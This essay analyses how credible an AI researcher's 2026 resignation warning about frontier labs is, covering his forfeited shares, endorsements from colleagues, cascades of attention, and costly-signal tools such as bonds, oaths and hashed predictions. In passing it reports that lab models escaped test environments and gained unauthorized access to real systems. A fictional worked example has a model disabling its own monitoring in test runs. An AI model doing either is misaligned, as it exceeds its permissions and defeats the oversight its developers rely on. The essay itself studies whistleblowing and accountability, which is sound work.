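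Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of any particular lapse. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that pressure to race would force it to cut corners. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He told TIME that he left because he had concluded that AI progress was speeding up and was not under control, according to *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, The Bhutanese's reprint of the interview. No single alarming discovery prompted his departure. Megyn Kelly's *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026) and other coverage called him a whistleblower, but he had not exposed hidden wrongdoing, as that word suggests.

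### How long he was at Anthropic

Coxon wrote that he had spent three years doing research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic," which could be misread as three years at each. He told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months. TechSpot reports that he was at OpenAI until July 2026, which would make his time at Anthropic about two months, and the software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, mentions critics who say it was six weeks.

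Four months is the most credible figure for Coxon's time at Anthropic. It comes from Coxon himself, and it fits his statement that he left two months before Anthropic's six-month vesting date. Anthropic also knows when he started and could have embarrassed him if he had lied. If the July date is right, he was about four months from vesting instead of two. Either way, he had seen far more of OpenAI than of Anthropic.

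### What leaving cost him

Coxon lost all his Anthropic shares by leaving when he did, but the size of his grant isn't public. Suppose it was worth $4 million and vested evenly over four years, except that the first six months' shares vested together at the end of the sixth month. Those first shares would be worth $500,000.

Resigning in September rather than November cost Coxon $500,000 and two months' salary, and gave him two months of his own time. About $333,000 of the $500,000 was for the four months he had already worked. A figure of $4 million would include another $3.5 million in pay for work he had not yet done, which he would also have lost by resigning in November.

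He may have expected the shares to be worth more. According to Nolan, Anthropic was reportedly aiming to go public as early as mid-October at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, about twice its valuation in the mid-2026 funding round. If the company had valued his grant at the earlier price, he could reasonably have expected the first $500,000 to be worth about $1 million.

The timing is the most informative part of the sacrifice. A researcher who simply disliked the job could have waited two months, collected the shares and posted the same seven messages. Someone who mainly wanted attention might have hurried, because a warning interests more reporters just before a huge stock market listing than just after it, but only if they valued the extra attention at more than $500,000.

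Leaving the industry could cost him more over time. If he could earn $1.4 million a year in salary and shares at a lab and $300,000 elsewhere, he would give up $1.1 million each year he stays away. He can end that loss at any time by taking another lab job, so this part of the signal becomes stronger the longer he keeps his word. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI with a similar warning in May 2024, joined Anthropic the same month.

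Coxon kept his OpenAI equity. Its value isn't public either, but he spent nearly three years at a company where stock-based pay averages $1.5 million per employee, so the equity may well be worth more than what he gave up. If it were worth $3 million and he had no other savings, losing $500,000 would have cost him about 14% of his wealth, compared with at least 85% for Daniel Kokotajlo's family.

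He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. That is true, but he owns OpenAI shares, which gave him a reason not to accuse that company of irresponsibility or suggest a ban that would hurt its business. The accusation itself put little of the shares' value at risk, because OpenAI had stopped threatening its critics' vested equity in 2024. The legal risk was probably low too, since his posts contain no test results or other obvious secrets.

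### What he stood to gain

Coxon became famous within a day. He gave interviews to TIME, Wired and Axios, and Gizmodo called him an overnight sensation. This kind of fame can lead to speaking fees, a book or a job at an advocacy group.

Earlier resignations suggest how much attention Coxon could have expected. Leike had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, and his post drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, reached about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon could hardly have expected more than 100 million. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks nobody involved knew the posts would spread so far.

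Coxon prepared to draw attention to his warning. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting him 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy reposted him with comments within 15 minutes. Lambert suspects that Coxon told safety advocacy groups about his plan in advance and asked them to spread the posts, and calls this normal practice.

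The preparation barely helps a listener judge Coxon's sincerity. Someone who thinks humanity is in danger and someone who wants to be famous both want as many readers as possible. The preparation does suggest that he didn't resign on impulse and had time to think about the shares.

A promise of money would matter much more. If an advocacy group had offered him a job or grant worth more than his lost shares, leaving would have cost him nothing overall. Some critics have alleged that he has links to fellowships connected with safety advocates. In paddo's view these allegations are weak, although nobody has answered them.

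### What his sacrifice adds to each claim

Coxon is very probably sincere, but a listener also needs to know how much his sincerity supports what he said. His message contains at least three claims, and he was better placed to judge some of them than others. The probabilities below are rough guesses to illustrate the method, and another listener could reasonably choose different ones.

| Claim | Chance before he resigned | Likelihood ratio of the resignation | Chance afterward |
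|---|---|---|---|
| Many people building frontier AI sincerely fear that it could cause extinction | 80% | 4 | 94% |
| Competition is pushing the labs to take irresponsible risks | 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Without a change of course, AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030 | 10% | 1.2 | 12% |

Coxon had worked among these people for three years, so he was in an excellent position to know about their fear. If very few of them were afraid, one would also be less likely to resign over it. The starting probability is high because prominent people had already said much the same in public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, and that Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance in 2025 that things would go "really, really badly." In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, described by Nolan, the typical respondent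 gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe.

Coxon adds a report that executives are more worried in private than they sound in interviews, which outsiders had little way of learning. His resignation also partly answers the objection that nobody who truly believed the warnings would keep building AI, because he stopped. The objection still applies to his colleagues who stayed. The phrase "the people building AI" covers thousands of them, and Lambert is not sure that most people at the labs share Coxon's views.

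The second claim is partly a value judgment. Few people dispute that the labs are racing, but whether that is irresponsible depends on what would happen if one of them stopped. Coxon's criticism of Anthropic rests mainly on its decision to race, which outsiders can see. His change of mind is still some evidence, since he chose Anthropic for its caution and decided within four months that it wasn't cautious enough. What both companies disclosed over the summer is better evidence. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that each announced that its models had broken out of a testing environment and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

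His sacrifice adds the least support to his claim that a catastrophe is coming. A pretraining researcher can see how fast models are improving, so he had good grounds for saying that progress was speeding up. But he had no special knowledge of whether safeguards would fail or governments would respond too late. Lambert's criticism of lab culture also suggests that the culture may make staff nearly as likely to fear a catastrophe when none is coming as when one is.

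### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (to ensure that AI far more capable than people acts as intended) and was "not clearly on track to."

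Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that more senior employees are more worried. He said researchers have no reliable way to align such systems, only methods that nudge them toward better behavior. Lichtenberg reported that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate."

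All three kept their jobs and shares, so they gave up much less by agreeing than Coxon did by resigning. They probably ran little risk of dismissal, since their chief executive had been giving alarming odds for at least a year. But they risked annoying colleagues whose wealth depended on the coming listing. If alarmed investors valued the company 1% lower, an employee with the average holding of about $44 million would lose $440,000.

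Hubinger's most telling statement was that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. This is harder to dismiss as advertising than his estimate of the risk, because finding a plan is his team's job and he was admitting that his own work had so far fallen short.

The three endorsements are independent evidence that someone at Anthropic is afraid, because each of the three is reporting his own fear. They cannot show how common the fear is. If only 50 of the company's roughly 5,000 employees shared it, three of them could easily have posted. Marks's remark about senior staff is more useful for judging how common it is, because it describes people other than himself.

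The three posts add little more information about the danger than one would, because Hubinger, Marks and Benton work on safety at the same company, see much of the same evidence and were all answering the same thread. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board on September 9, is somewhat more independent. He wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. But his warning is conditional, and he gave no date.

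Hubinger's estimate doesn't confirm Coxon's timing either. Coxon wrote about the end of this decade, while Hubinger's ten years run until 2036. Someone could agree with Hubinger and still think that extinction before 2031 is very unlikely.

### The skeptics' objections and Amodei's reply

According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing before the listing. The marketing theory fits Coxon poorly because he no longer held Anthropic shares, called the company irresponsible, and raised the possibility of a ban on improving its product. The theory is more plausible for current employees, although Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan would be an unlikely way to attract investors.

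In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That forecast was wrong, which is a good reason to distrust confident dates from people who have just left a lab. Coxon was more careful, since he reported what his colleagues believed could happen. This also makes his warning harder to prove wrong, because people at the labs will still have been afraid even if everyone is alive in 2031.

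A CNN story carried by KEYT notes that Coxon's claims were not new and that Anthropic began when worried employees left OpenAI. His posts should therefore have changed a well-informed reader's mind less than that of someone hearing the argument for the first time, but repetition doesn't make the claims less likely to be true. Anthropic's founding does show that people can leave a lab out of sincere concern and then build the same technology themselves.

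Forlini (2026) criticizes Coxon for not explaining what people should do. Coxon did suggest agreements between labs and perhaps a temporary ban, and he urged researchers to demand different conditions. But he didn't explain how a ban would work or how to persuade other countries to join, so her criticism is fair on policy, though it doesn't bear on whether the danger is real.

Amodei mostly agreed with Coxon. On September 13 he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," paddo reports. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that "we need to slow down." A day earlier he had published his first essay on pacing AI development, in which he wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Coxon thought a temporary ban might be necessary. He also objected to private companies making this gamble at all, while Amodei wanted Anthropic to keep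 building.

In paddo's view, Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing, and his agreement changed nothing. This is roughly right about the interview. Disagreeing would have meant contradicting his own earlier warnings and several senior employees, so agreeing may have been the easiest response even for an executive who wasn't very worried. The interview adds a little support to the claim that lab leaders are afraid, and almost none to the case for a ban, which Amodei rejected.

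### Why reach is no measure of credibility

By September 13, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's.

| | Jan Leike | Mrinank Sharma | Jacob Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigned | May 2024, from OpenAI | February 2026, from Anthropic | September 2026, from Anthropic |
| Work | Co-led research on controlling advanced AI | Safeguards | Pretraining |
| Main warning | Safety had taken second place to products | The world was in peril | The labs were gambling with people's lives |
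| Views | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | Over 100 million within days |

If expertise determined audience size, Leike would have had the largest audience of the three. He had led safety research at the company he criticized and had first-hand knowledge of the internal priorities he complained about.

Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing. Few people had strong feelings about data centers when Leike resigned, but by September 2026 a Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 64% of respondents did not think building them rapidly was a good thing. Lambert points to fear, which spreads easily, and to the summer's news about escaped AI agents and mathematical breakthroughs. The main reason, according to paddo, was that people inside the labs publicly agreed with Coxon. All of these may have contributed, but only the agreement from people inside the labs is evidence for any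 of Coxon's claims.

Very large audiences can also form through an information cascade, in which people copy earlier people instead of relying on their own judgment. Suppose people decide one at a time whether to share a warning that initially has a 50% chance of being true. Each forms a private opinion that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier people did, and shares the warning if it seems more likely true than false. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own opinion.

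If the first two people share the warning, the third should share it even if her own opinion is that it's false, because their two opinions outweigh her one. The fourth person learns nothing from the third person's decision and faces the same choice, as does everyone after. Even when a million people have shared the warning, an observer has the evidence of only two opinions, which raises the probability that the warning is true from 50% to about 84%. If the warning is false, there is a 9% chance that the first two people will both misjudge it and start the cascade.

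The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe a related process, the availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep encountering it, so they repeat it, and others encounter it more often. This can happen without anyone reasoning about what earlier people knew. As Lichtenberg notes, a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

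Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people reveal opinions they already held once they see others doing so. If Hubinger and Marks had been worried for years and spoke more bluntly because Coxon had gone first, their posts were evidence of opinion inside Anthropic. Reposts of the thread by outsiders were not.

A huge audience makes a claim more credible if someone in it can check the claim. Anthropic and many of its employees know the company's vesting rules, so inventing the story about his shares would have been a considerable risk for Coxon. But none of the millions of readers could check whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030.

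The reach of Coxon's posts also changes how listeners should judge the next resignation. A researcher who leaves with a similar warning now knows it might draw more than 100 million views, and can hope for more attention than Coxon had reason to expect. The same financial sacrifice would therefore be somewhat weaker evidence of sincerity.

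## Making a warning costly on purpose

Outsiders had to guess how much Jacob Coxon gave up, because the size of his grant isn't public. An insider who plans a warning can decide what to put at stake and tell listeners, so they don't have to guess.

Telling the truth may not make an insider's warning more believable. In two laboratory experiments reported in *Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), people recorded true and false video messages about news events. The speakers expected viewers to find the true messages more believable, but viewers did not. An honest insider may make the same mistake and so see no need to make a warning costly.

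### Sinking costs and tying hands

Governments have a similar problem when they threaten war, because each wants its rival to believe the threat whether or not it would fight. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) describes two solutions. Leaders can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. They can also tie their hands by making a public threat that will lose them support at home if they back down.

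In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon adds that the model's reason for ruling out bluffing doesn't seem to hold in every real crisis.

An insider can tie her hands in much the same way. She might announce that she will resign on March 1 unless her lab publishes a particular safety test. She loses nothing if the lab publishes it, but otherwise she has to resign or become known as someone who backed down. The announcement also makes a fight more likely, since a manager who would have given way in private may refuse to do so in public.

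Most warnings are factual claims rather than threats, and a speaker can back a factual claim with a bond, a sum they lose only if the claim proves false. Because the speaker keeps the money if the claim is true, a bond costs an honest speaker much less than burning the same amount.

| | Expected cost if she thinks the claim is 90% likely | Expected cost if she thinks it is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
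| Burning $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Posting a $1 million bond | $100,000 | $800,000 |

Suppose being believed is worth $500,000 to each speaker. Burning money can't separate them, because both would burn any amount less than that. A $1 million bond can, because the confident speaker expects to lose only 10% of it and the doubtful one 80%. Posting it would leave the confident speaker $400,000 ahead on average and the doubtful one $300,000 behind. Any bond between $625,000 and $5 million would work.

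The size of a bond also indicates how confident the speaker is. Someone who values being believed at $500,000 will post a $1 million bond only if she thinks the claim is more than 50% likely to be true, and a $2.5 million bond only if she thinks it is more than 80% likely. People who sincerely hold a belief but suspect they could be wrong may still resign over it, but a large bond would deter many of them. It wouldn't deter people who are overconfident, though many of them will eventually lose their money.

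Someone has to judge whether the claim backed by a bond was true, and that judge can make mistakes. If the judge failed to confirm 30% of true claims because the company kept the evidence hidden, the confident speaker's expected loss on a $1 million bond would rise from $100,000 to $370,000. The doubtful speaker's would rise from $800,000 to $860,000. The bond would still separate the two, but $270,000 of the confident speaker's expected loss would come from the company's secrecy and only $100,000 from her own uncertainty.

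### The four mechanisms for one person

Fearon's two types of cost differ in their timing and in whether they are conditional. The sender bears sunk costs immediately, whatever happens, and tied-hands costs later, only if they back down. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) varied timing and conditionality separately, which produced two more types. CSET applied all four to governments and AI companies. For example, it treated public commitments to test models as tying hands and registration requirements as sunk costs. An individual can also use a version of each type.

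| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Example for an AI insider |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever happens | Forfeiting unvested shares |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens | Staying out of the AI industry for five years |
| Tied hands | Later, only if the claim fails | Promising $100,000 to charity if a forecast is wrong |
| Reducible costs | Now, but she can recover them if the claim holds up | Putting $100,000 in escrow and getting it back if the forecast is right |

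Quek points out that listeners have reason to discount installment costs because the sender may stop incurring them. A researcher who promises to stay out of the industry can take another lab job next year. She could make the promise more believable by signing a contract to give away a large sum if she does, which adds a tied-hands cost to the installment costs.

Reducible costs include preparations that leave someone with less to lose from carrying out a threat. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel at Guantanamo, which reduced the losses the United States would suffer in a war. Quek compares this to packing your bags before threatening to move out. An employee who has saved a year's living expenses and hired a lawyer makes a more believable threat to resign. If she has also lined up a well-paid job elsewhere, her threat becomes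 more believable still, but her resignation would be weaker evidence that she fears anything.

In practice, a costly signal usually combines several types of cost. Slantchev, a political scientist, argues that military actions both sink costs and tie hands. A public resignation also does both. The speaker loses their shares whatever happens, which is a sunk cost, and their hands are tied because their reputation will suffer if the warning proves false.

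In December 2017, Quek ran online experiments with 1,707 American adults to test how people respond to each type of cost. Participants read about an invented country that threatened war over territory. Each person learned that the threat carried one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

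| Type of cost | Average rating, cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost helped a threat only when the sender could recover it. Large costs raised the rating in every row, though the increase from 4.00 to 4.35 for installments could be chance. The rows are hard to compare because threats that cost nothing scored from 3.11 to 4.45, apparently just because Quek described them differently. The participants were also judging threats by imaginary countries, which is quite different from judging a researcher's claims about an AI model. An insider can still tentatively conclude that a token sacrifice may add nothing and that money in escrow may impress people more than a promise to pay later.

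### Giving up or donating shares

An insider who resigns just before her shares vest, or who is prepared to lose vested equity as Daniel Kokotajlo was, shows that she isn't speaking for that money. She loses the full amount even if her warning is right. Donating vested shares at least does some good with the money and removes a reason to doubt her later statements, because she no longer gains when the share price rises.

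It is hard to tell how much a donation costs the donor, however. The donor may get a tax deduction and usually cares about the charity's work. Some companies also match donations. In the LessWrong thread *evhub's Shortform*, evhub asked what Anthropic should do differently, and several replies discussed how the company matches employees' donations of shares. Anthropic adds three dollars for each dollar donated by employees who joined before about the middle of 2024, and one dollar for each dollar from those who joined later. Neel Nanda, who worked there before joining Google DeepMind, wrote that he had considered the match part of his compensation.

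Under the older terms, an employee's $1 million donation results in $4 million going to charity, so even someone with no fear of AI might happily donate. A donation is better evidence if the donor makes it when she gives the warning, can't take it back, and sends it to an organization that is unlikely to hire or fund her later. A pledge she made on joining the company is no evidence about a danger she discovered afterward.

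### Bets and dated forecasts

An insider who bets on her own claim can expect to profit if she is honest, but she may struggle to find anyone to bet against, because a sensible person won't bet on a lab's test results against someone who has read them. Using confidential information to bet may also break her employment contract, and sometimes the law. She could instead pledge to pay a charity if she is wrong, which doesn't require an opponent, though she should still ask a lawyer whether stating the claim would reveal a secret.

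A dated forecast with no money staked on it costs an honest speaker almost nothing, so it proves little on the day she makes it. It becomes useful later, as she builds a record that others can check. The method fails if she words her forecasts vaguely or if people hear only about the ones that came true.

A speaker who wants to alarm people may also be tempted to say 90% when she believes 20%. She can remove much of the temptation by agreeing to pay more the further her stated probability turns out to be from the outcome. Suppose she states a probability p and agrees to pay $100,000 × (1 − p)² if the event happens and $100,000 × p² if it doesn't. If she really thinks the probability is q, she expects to pay

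$100,000 × [q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²].

The slope of this expression with respect to p is $200,000 × (p − q), so her expected payment is lowest when p equals q. If she believes the probability is 20%, she expects to pay $16,000 for saying 20% and $65,000 for saying 90%. The rule deters that exaggeration as long as the added alarm is worth less than $49,000 to her.

### Why bets on extinction don't work

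The most serious warnings are about human extinction, and if one comes true, nobody will be left to collect on a bet. A bond that the speaker forfeits if humanity is still here on January 1, 2031 avoids this problem, but few people who warn about extinction think it is likely by a particular year. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by then at 10% expects to lose $900,000 of a $1 million bond, and someone who puts it at 1% expects to lose $990,000. These expected losses are too similar to tell the two speakers apart.

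Another approach is to pay the person giving the warning up front. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by the start of 2030. These terms amount to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so someone who needed cash might accept them without fearing AI at all. If the sum were large, the lender would want security, and the borrower would have to set aside the money she had hoped to spend before the world ended.

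A more practical option is for the insider to bet money on events that should come before the catastrophe if the warning is right, such as an outside evaluator reporting by the end of 2027 that a released model has disabled its own monitoring. Suppose such a report has a 60% chance if the world is heading for an AI catastrophe and a 20% chance if it isn't. A listener who had put the chance of catastrophe at 10% should raise it to 25% if the report appears and lower it to about 5% if it doesn't. The insider still has to argue that the report is that much more likely if a catastrophe is coming, since winning the bet wouldn't show it.

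### Sworn statements and complaints to regulators

Under US federal law, a witness who swears to something important that she does not believe commits perjury and can go to prison for up to five years. A sincere mistake is not perjury. A sworn statement is therefore evidence of sincerity, and an honest insider who makes one faces little beyond legal fees and some hostile questioning. It is most useful for things she saw herself, such as when a test took place and who received the results. A sworn forecast is much weaker evidence, because it is very hard to prove that she didn't believe it.

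Oaths can influence people even when lying carries no legal penalty. In *Truth Telling Under Oath* (2019), Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues gave people in a laboratory a financial reason to lie. Taking an oath first halved falsehoods when the experiment labeled false messages as lies, but had a weaker effect when the wording was neutral. In *Who'll stop lying under oath?* (2020), they and their colleagues found that an oath reduced the number of people who lied partially when declaring income for tax in experiments, but not the number of chronic liars. A determined bluffer will probably take the oath too, so listeners should care more about whether a lie could be caught than about whether the speaker swore to tell the truth.

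Boudreau and a co-author ran experiments in which competing experts made statements to people acting as jurors. Competition alone produced enough truthful statements for the jurors to make better decisions. When the researchers added a penalty for lying or a threat of verification, the experts became more truthful and the jurors' decisions improved further. An insider could use this by asking a legislative committee to question her and an executive from her lab under the same oath. If the executive refused, that would be only mild evidence in the insider's favor, because lawyers often advise innocent clients to refuse too.

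A complaint to a regulator is less useful for proving sincerity, since most outsiders can't read it, and filing one may protect an employee who expects to lose her job anyway. But it reaches someone who may be able to demand the company's records. An honest insider has to spend time on it, get legal advice and risk her managers working out who complained. The complaint achieves little if the regulator has no authority over the problem, lacks people who understand it, or takes two years to investigate a model that the lab will release next month.

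### Sealing a prediction with a hash

An insider may want to be able to prove later what she predicted today, without revealing it now. A cryptographic hash function lets her do this. The widely used SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same string.

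An insider writes her prediction, runs it through a hash function and publishes the resulting string. When she is ready, she publishes the text, and anyone can run the function to confirm that the string matches. She should also add a long series of random characters to the text before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who suspected that the text was "Model X failed the March test" could hash that sentence and check whether the strings matched.

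The hash proves that the text existed when she published the string. She gives up nothing by posting it, so it doesn't show that she believed the text. Three yes-or-no events can turn out in eight ways, so a bluffer can post eight hashes, one for each combination, and later reveal only the text that got everything right. To prevent this, an insider should announce how many hashes she has posted and when she will reveal the texts, and listeners should count any text she fails to reveal as a wrong prediction.

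A hash also only postpones the confidentiality problem. If her contract forbids publishing the text in 2026, it may still forbid it in 2028. She might be able to show the text to an official instead.

### Joint statements with a threshold

Colleagues who agree with a warning may each be willing to speak only if enough others do. They can privately sign a conditional statement, and an organizer they trust publishes all the names together once a set number have signed. If too few people sign, the organizer publishes nothing.

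Suppose a researcher will accept up to a 10% chance of losing her job. If her lab would be 50% likely to fire a lone critic but only 2% likely to fire any given signer in a group of 50, she won't speak alone, but she will sign a statement that is published only if 50 people sign. If too few people sign, she doesn't risk her job unless someone leaks the list.

A well-chosen threshold can also make publication informative. If 30% of a 200-person department would sign when their test results were alarming and 10% would sign when they weren't, the organizer could expect about 60 signatures in the first case and 20 in the second. With a threshold of 40, the statement would almost always appear in the first case and almost never in the second if people decided independently. In practice they talk to each other, so one persuasive colleague could be responsible for many of the signatures. If the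 threshold is too high, the public will hear nothing even though dozens of researchers may be worried.

Because signing is safer, each signature is weaker evidence of how strongly the signer feels. But the total shows how common a view is, which a single resignation can't show, especially if the organizer reports how many people had the chance to sign. More simply, Anthropic could poll all its employees every quarter on when they expect AGI and publish the results, as one commenter in evhub's thread suggested. A poll would include people who would never sign anything, though many employees might not answer frankly unless an outside pollster ran it.

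### Whether sacrifice persuades people

Some of the best evidence on whether people respond to this kind of signal comes from a solar panel campaign that ran in Connecticut towns between 2012 and 2015. Volunteer organizers encouraged their neighbors to install panels at a group price. In *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018), Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues compared 58 of these towns, which had 1.4 million residents in total. Organizers who had themselves installed panels through the program recruited 62.8% more residents than organizers who had not. A draft of the paper that covered 56 towns reported a difference of 38%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

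Organizers who bought panels may have been keener and worked harder. Kraft-Todd and colleagues addressed this in the draft by looking at whether the organizers' roofs were suitable for panels. Some roofs were too shaded or the wrong shape, which should have nothing to do with the owner's enthusiasm. The researchers used roof suitability to isolate the effect of an organizer installing panels, and estimated it at about 27 additional installations per town.

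In an online experiment, 200 people read an organizer's appeal to install solar panels and rated how likely they were to do so on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.06 among those told that the organizer had installed panels himself and 3.97 among those told that he hadn't. In a second experiment, 399 people also learned what the organizer had said when he thought he was speaking in confidence. Their average rating was 4.89 when he had no panels but privately believed in them, and 2.46 when he had installed panels but privately doubted their benefits.

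The participants therefore cared mainly about what the organizer believed, and inferred this from his actions when they had no better evidence. Kraft-Todd and colleagues compare this to watching someone eat a wild mushroom. Eating it is more convincing than saying it's safe, because a person who thought it was poisonous wouldn't eat it.

An AI researcher who warns of catastrophe while building more powerful models is like an organizer without solar panels. Leaving the industry should make her more persuasive. Reliable evidence of what she and her colleagues say in private, such as internal messages, should also help, and the second experiment suggests such evidence could matter more than leaving. But participants in that experiment had no reason to doubt what they learned about the organizer's private views, whereas a lab could dispute a leaked message or say it lacked context.

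Speakers also seem more credible when they argue against their own interests. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) write that research has consistently found this, and give the example of a politician who declines to take a pro-environmental position in front of environmentalists. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read the views of a convicted criminal. He was much more persuasive when he argued for giving the courts more power than when he argued for giving them less. The effect depends on what listeners think the speaker's interests are. If they believe fear sells AI, a lab employee's warning won't surprise them, even if she gives up a great deal to make it.

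An insider should disclose her interests. In an experiment reported in *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013), judges who knew a speaker's incentives and saw the speaker's behavior could tell lies from truth almost perfectly. The researchers had designed an incentive that predicted lying, so outsiders can't expect to judge AI employees as accurately. But if an insider publishes her shareholdings, job offers and payments from advocacy groups, listeners can judge her by something more useful than how sincere she looks.

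None of these experiments shows that people give sacrifice the right amount of weight. An organizer who installed solar panels would presumably have persuaded his neighbors just as well if he had been wrong about them.

### A worked example

Nadia is a fictional engineer at a fictional lab. In January 2027 she sees a new model switch off its own monitoring in 12 of 50 test runs. The safety report the lab sends to the state in February doesn't seem to mention the test, and she suspects her managers left it out deliberately.

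She can't easily prove what her managers intended, so she leaves that out of her claim. It is much easier to check whether the report omitted the test.

| Part of the warning | Nadia's choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | The February report omitted a January test in which the model disabled its monitoring in at least 10 of 50 runs |
| Date | A decision by December 31, 2027 |
| Judge | A retired judge with a technical adviser, neither of whom has ties to Nadia or the lab |
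| Stake | $300,000 in escrow, a fifth of her savings, which goes to a charity she has no connection with if the judge finds the claim false |
| Lawful channel | A sworn report to the state attorney general |

Nadia sees a lawyer first, because copying test results or describing them in public could break the law or her contract. Her report to the attorney general names the files and the people who have them, so officials can demand the records before anyone deletes them. She then publishes a hash of her full claim and announces the stake, the judge and the date, without describing the test. Once she can legally reveal the text, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that she didn't change it. She also offers colleagues who saw the test a joint statement, which will appear only if five of them sign.

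Next, Nadia has to decide what happens to the stake if the lab refuses to cooperate and the judge never sees the records. Suppose the judge has a 60% chance of being able to reach a decision, and any decision will be correct. Nadia is only 90% sure of her claim because she may have missed an appendix. A bluffer who thought the same claim was 20% likely to be true could post the same stake.

| If the judge can't decide | Nadia's expected loss | The bluffer's expected loss |
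|---|---|---|
| The escrow agent returns the money | $18,000 | $144,000 |
| The money goes to charity | $138,000 | $264,000 |

The bluffer expects to lose $126,000 more than Nadia under either rule. But if each of them values being believed at $100,000, the bluffer would keep quiet under both rules, and Nadia would give her warning only under the first. She therefore chooses that rule, which returns her money if the judge can't decide. With any stake between about $210,000 and $1.7 million, she would give the warning and the bluffer wouldn't, so she has no reason to risk the rest of her savings.

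A bluffer could exploit this rule by choosing a claim that a judge has almost no chance of deciding. If the chance of a decision were 5%, the bluffer would expect to lose only $12,000 of the $300,000. Listeners should therefore ask how the judge will get the evidence before giving weight to the size of the stake.

### Keeping access, and getting someone to check

Nadia can do all of this without resigning. Resigning would be further evidence of her sincerity, but the stake and the sworn report already provide a good deal. If she left, she couldn't see the next test, question her managers or keep track of where the records are, and her replacement might be less likely to object.

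Staying has drawbacks too. The lab may move an employee who stays to work where she sees nothing important, and her salary and shares may gradually make her more forgiving. An engineer who says that her lab hid a test result can reasonably stay to help expose it. But if she says that nobody should be building these systems, she will have to explain why she still does, and leaving would resolve that better than anything she could put at stake while staying.

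If Nadia can lawfully give officials the test record itself, it will support her claim far more than any sacrifice would. In the earlier example, a resignation raised a listener's belief from 10% to 22%. Suppose an authenticated record, read alongside the February report, is 50 times as likely to exist if her claim is true as if it is false. It would raise the same listener's belief from 10% to 85%, even if Nadia had risked nothing and wanted to embarrass her manager. If the record didn't settle whether the behavior was real, an outside evaluator could show whether it was by repeating the test on the same model.

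With regular outside checks, fewer employees would need to prove their sincerity. Another commenter in evhub's thread proposed that Anthropic let government officials, or an outside group such as METR, interview its staff about the capabilities and dangers of its models. An engineer could then answer a direct question instead of volunteering a warning, though she might still hesitate if her employer chose who took part.

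Until such checks are routine, a sacrifice can help by persuading someone to investigate. Suppose the attorney general's office only has the staff to pursue complaints it thinks are at least 30% likely to be true, and it gives Nadia's a 20% chance. If people with true claims are three times as likely to put up a stake like hers as people with false ones, her stake raises the office's estimate to 43%, and the office asks the lab for its records.
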